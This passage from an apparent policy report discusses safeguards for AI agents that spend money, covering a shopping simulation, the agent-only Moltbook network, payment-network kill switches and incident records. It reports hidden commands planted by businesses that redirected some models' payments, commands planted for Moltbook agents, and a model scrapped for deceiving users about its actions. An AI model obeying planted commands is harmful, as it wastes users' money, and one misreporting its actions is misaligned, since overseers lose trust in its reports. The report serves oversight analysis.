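Some businesses in the experiment tried to deceive the assistants with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about rivals, or hidden commands to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

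These models are old. Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change* that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024 and may now be growing faster, so the exact scores are a poor guide to today's agents. A more lasting limitation is that no participant in the simulation learned from earlier rounds. Real businesses would notice that speed wins, or which false claims work, and adapt. Because the simulation leaves out this adaptation, it shows where a feedback loop could start but not how far it would go.

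Some trading simulations let programs respond to one another repeatedly. 凤凰网 describes a study at the Wharton business school in which trading programs, without communicating, gradually reached results like those of price manipulation, much as pricing software can learn to coordinate.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit, opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only, with people invited to watch them interact outside a laboratory. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If these figures are right, at least 1.3 million of the agents had never written a post.

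Researchers disagree about how independent the agents on Moltbook were. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society with no human users involved. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also got around the site's verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden commands for other agents to read. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites reports that the site did little or nothing to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. A dramatic post on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

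Much of the activity was also shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that the network was connected much like a human one, but suggests that it may imitate human interaction only superficially, without sustained exchanges. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), agents hardly ever argued and their votes carried little information. But some of the most prominent agents had commercial purposes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one that helped other agents launch cryptocurrency tokens and another for sending tips.

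The most useful finding for oversight comes from *Form Without Function*, which reports that hard limits in Moltbook's instructions to agents changed behaviour overnight, including the amount of posting and spam, while agents largely ignored gentle guidance. Other traits, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, stayed the same because they came from the underlying models. A site can thus control how much agents do more easily than how they do it. Moltbook could act quickly because, like the Chicago exchange, it ran the only venue.

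### Which safeguards carry over to personal agents?

Many more people can now get agents that spend money or send messages for them. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 and on 2 December made them available worldwide on its Plus plan, which costs less than the plans that already included them (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg heavily promoted Meta's agent, Muse, in late September as a new product on a par with Instagram and WhatsApp. Muse is free, but Dots require a paid plan.

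These agents buy from thousands of shops, so unlike with E-minis, there is no single price that could trigger a halt. OpenAI can suspend Dots and Meta can suspend Muse, but neither can stop the other's agents. The best substitute for an exchange may be the payment system. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that cutting off access to networks such as Visa could serve as a "kill switch", since agents can do little at scale without money. Cutting off payments would not affect agents that only post or send email. It could also leave people without purchases they depend on, so cutting off one faulty agent is much easier to justify than cutting off all of them.

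To cut off the right agent, a payment company has to know which transactions come from it. Bank Underground therefore raises the possibility of mandatory registration. Each agent's identifier could name the company that runs it, the model it uses and the person it acts for. That would let an overseer see whether thousands of odd purchases came from one model, but it would also create a detailed record of people's spending. Experience on Moltbook suggests that registration helps little if people and agents can easily pose as each other.

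Limits on each transaction protect individual users but not the market. If 10 million agents each have a limit of $100 and all accept the same false offer, they can spend $1 billion. A payment network could also limit the total, for example by delaying purchases from any seller whose sales to agents suddenly rise to 50 times their usual level. This rule would also delay sales of a product that had become popular, so a short pause would be better than a refusal.

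User approval is another safeguard. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent called a Dot notices that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, but starts a refund request only once the user agrees. Asking about every small purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them. It makes more sense to ask only about large or unusual transactions and to set clear rules for who pays when an agent makes a mistake on the others.

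Those rules remain unsettled. Breeden counted consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for payments by agents. Liability matters particularly where the company gains from a purchase. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. If Meta also had to refund purchases that Muse made wrongly, it would have more reason to prevent them. A shop that plants hidden commands or a user who gives reckless instructions should bear some of the cost, but deciding who pays requires a record of what happened.

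The regulators had such a record in 2010. The exchange's data identified the accounts on both sides of every trade and gave its time to the nearest second. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) shows that the regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings in under five months. When an agent buys something, the AI company, the shop and the payment company may each hold part of the record. A duty to report serious incidents would work only if all three had to keep their records in a form that investigators could match. The agent's own description of its actions would not be enough. The day before OpenAI launched Dots, it announced that it had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done.
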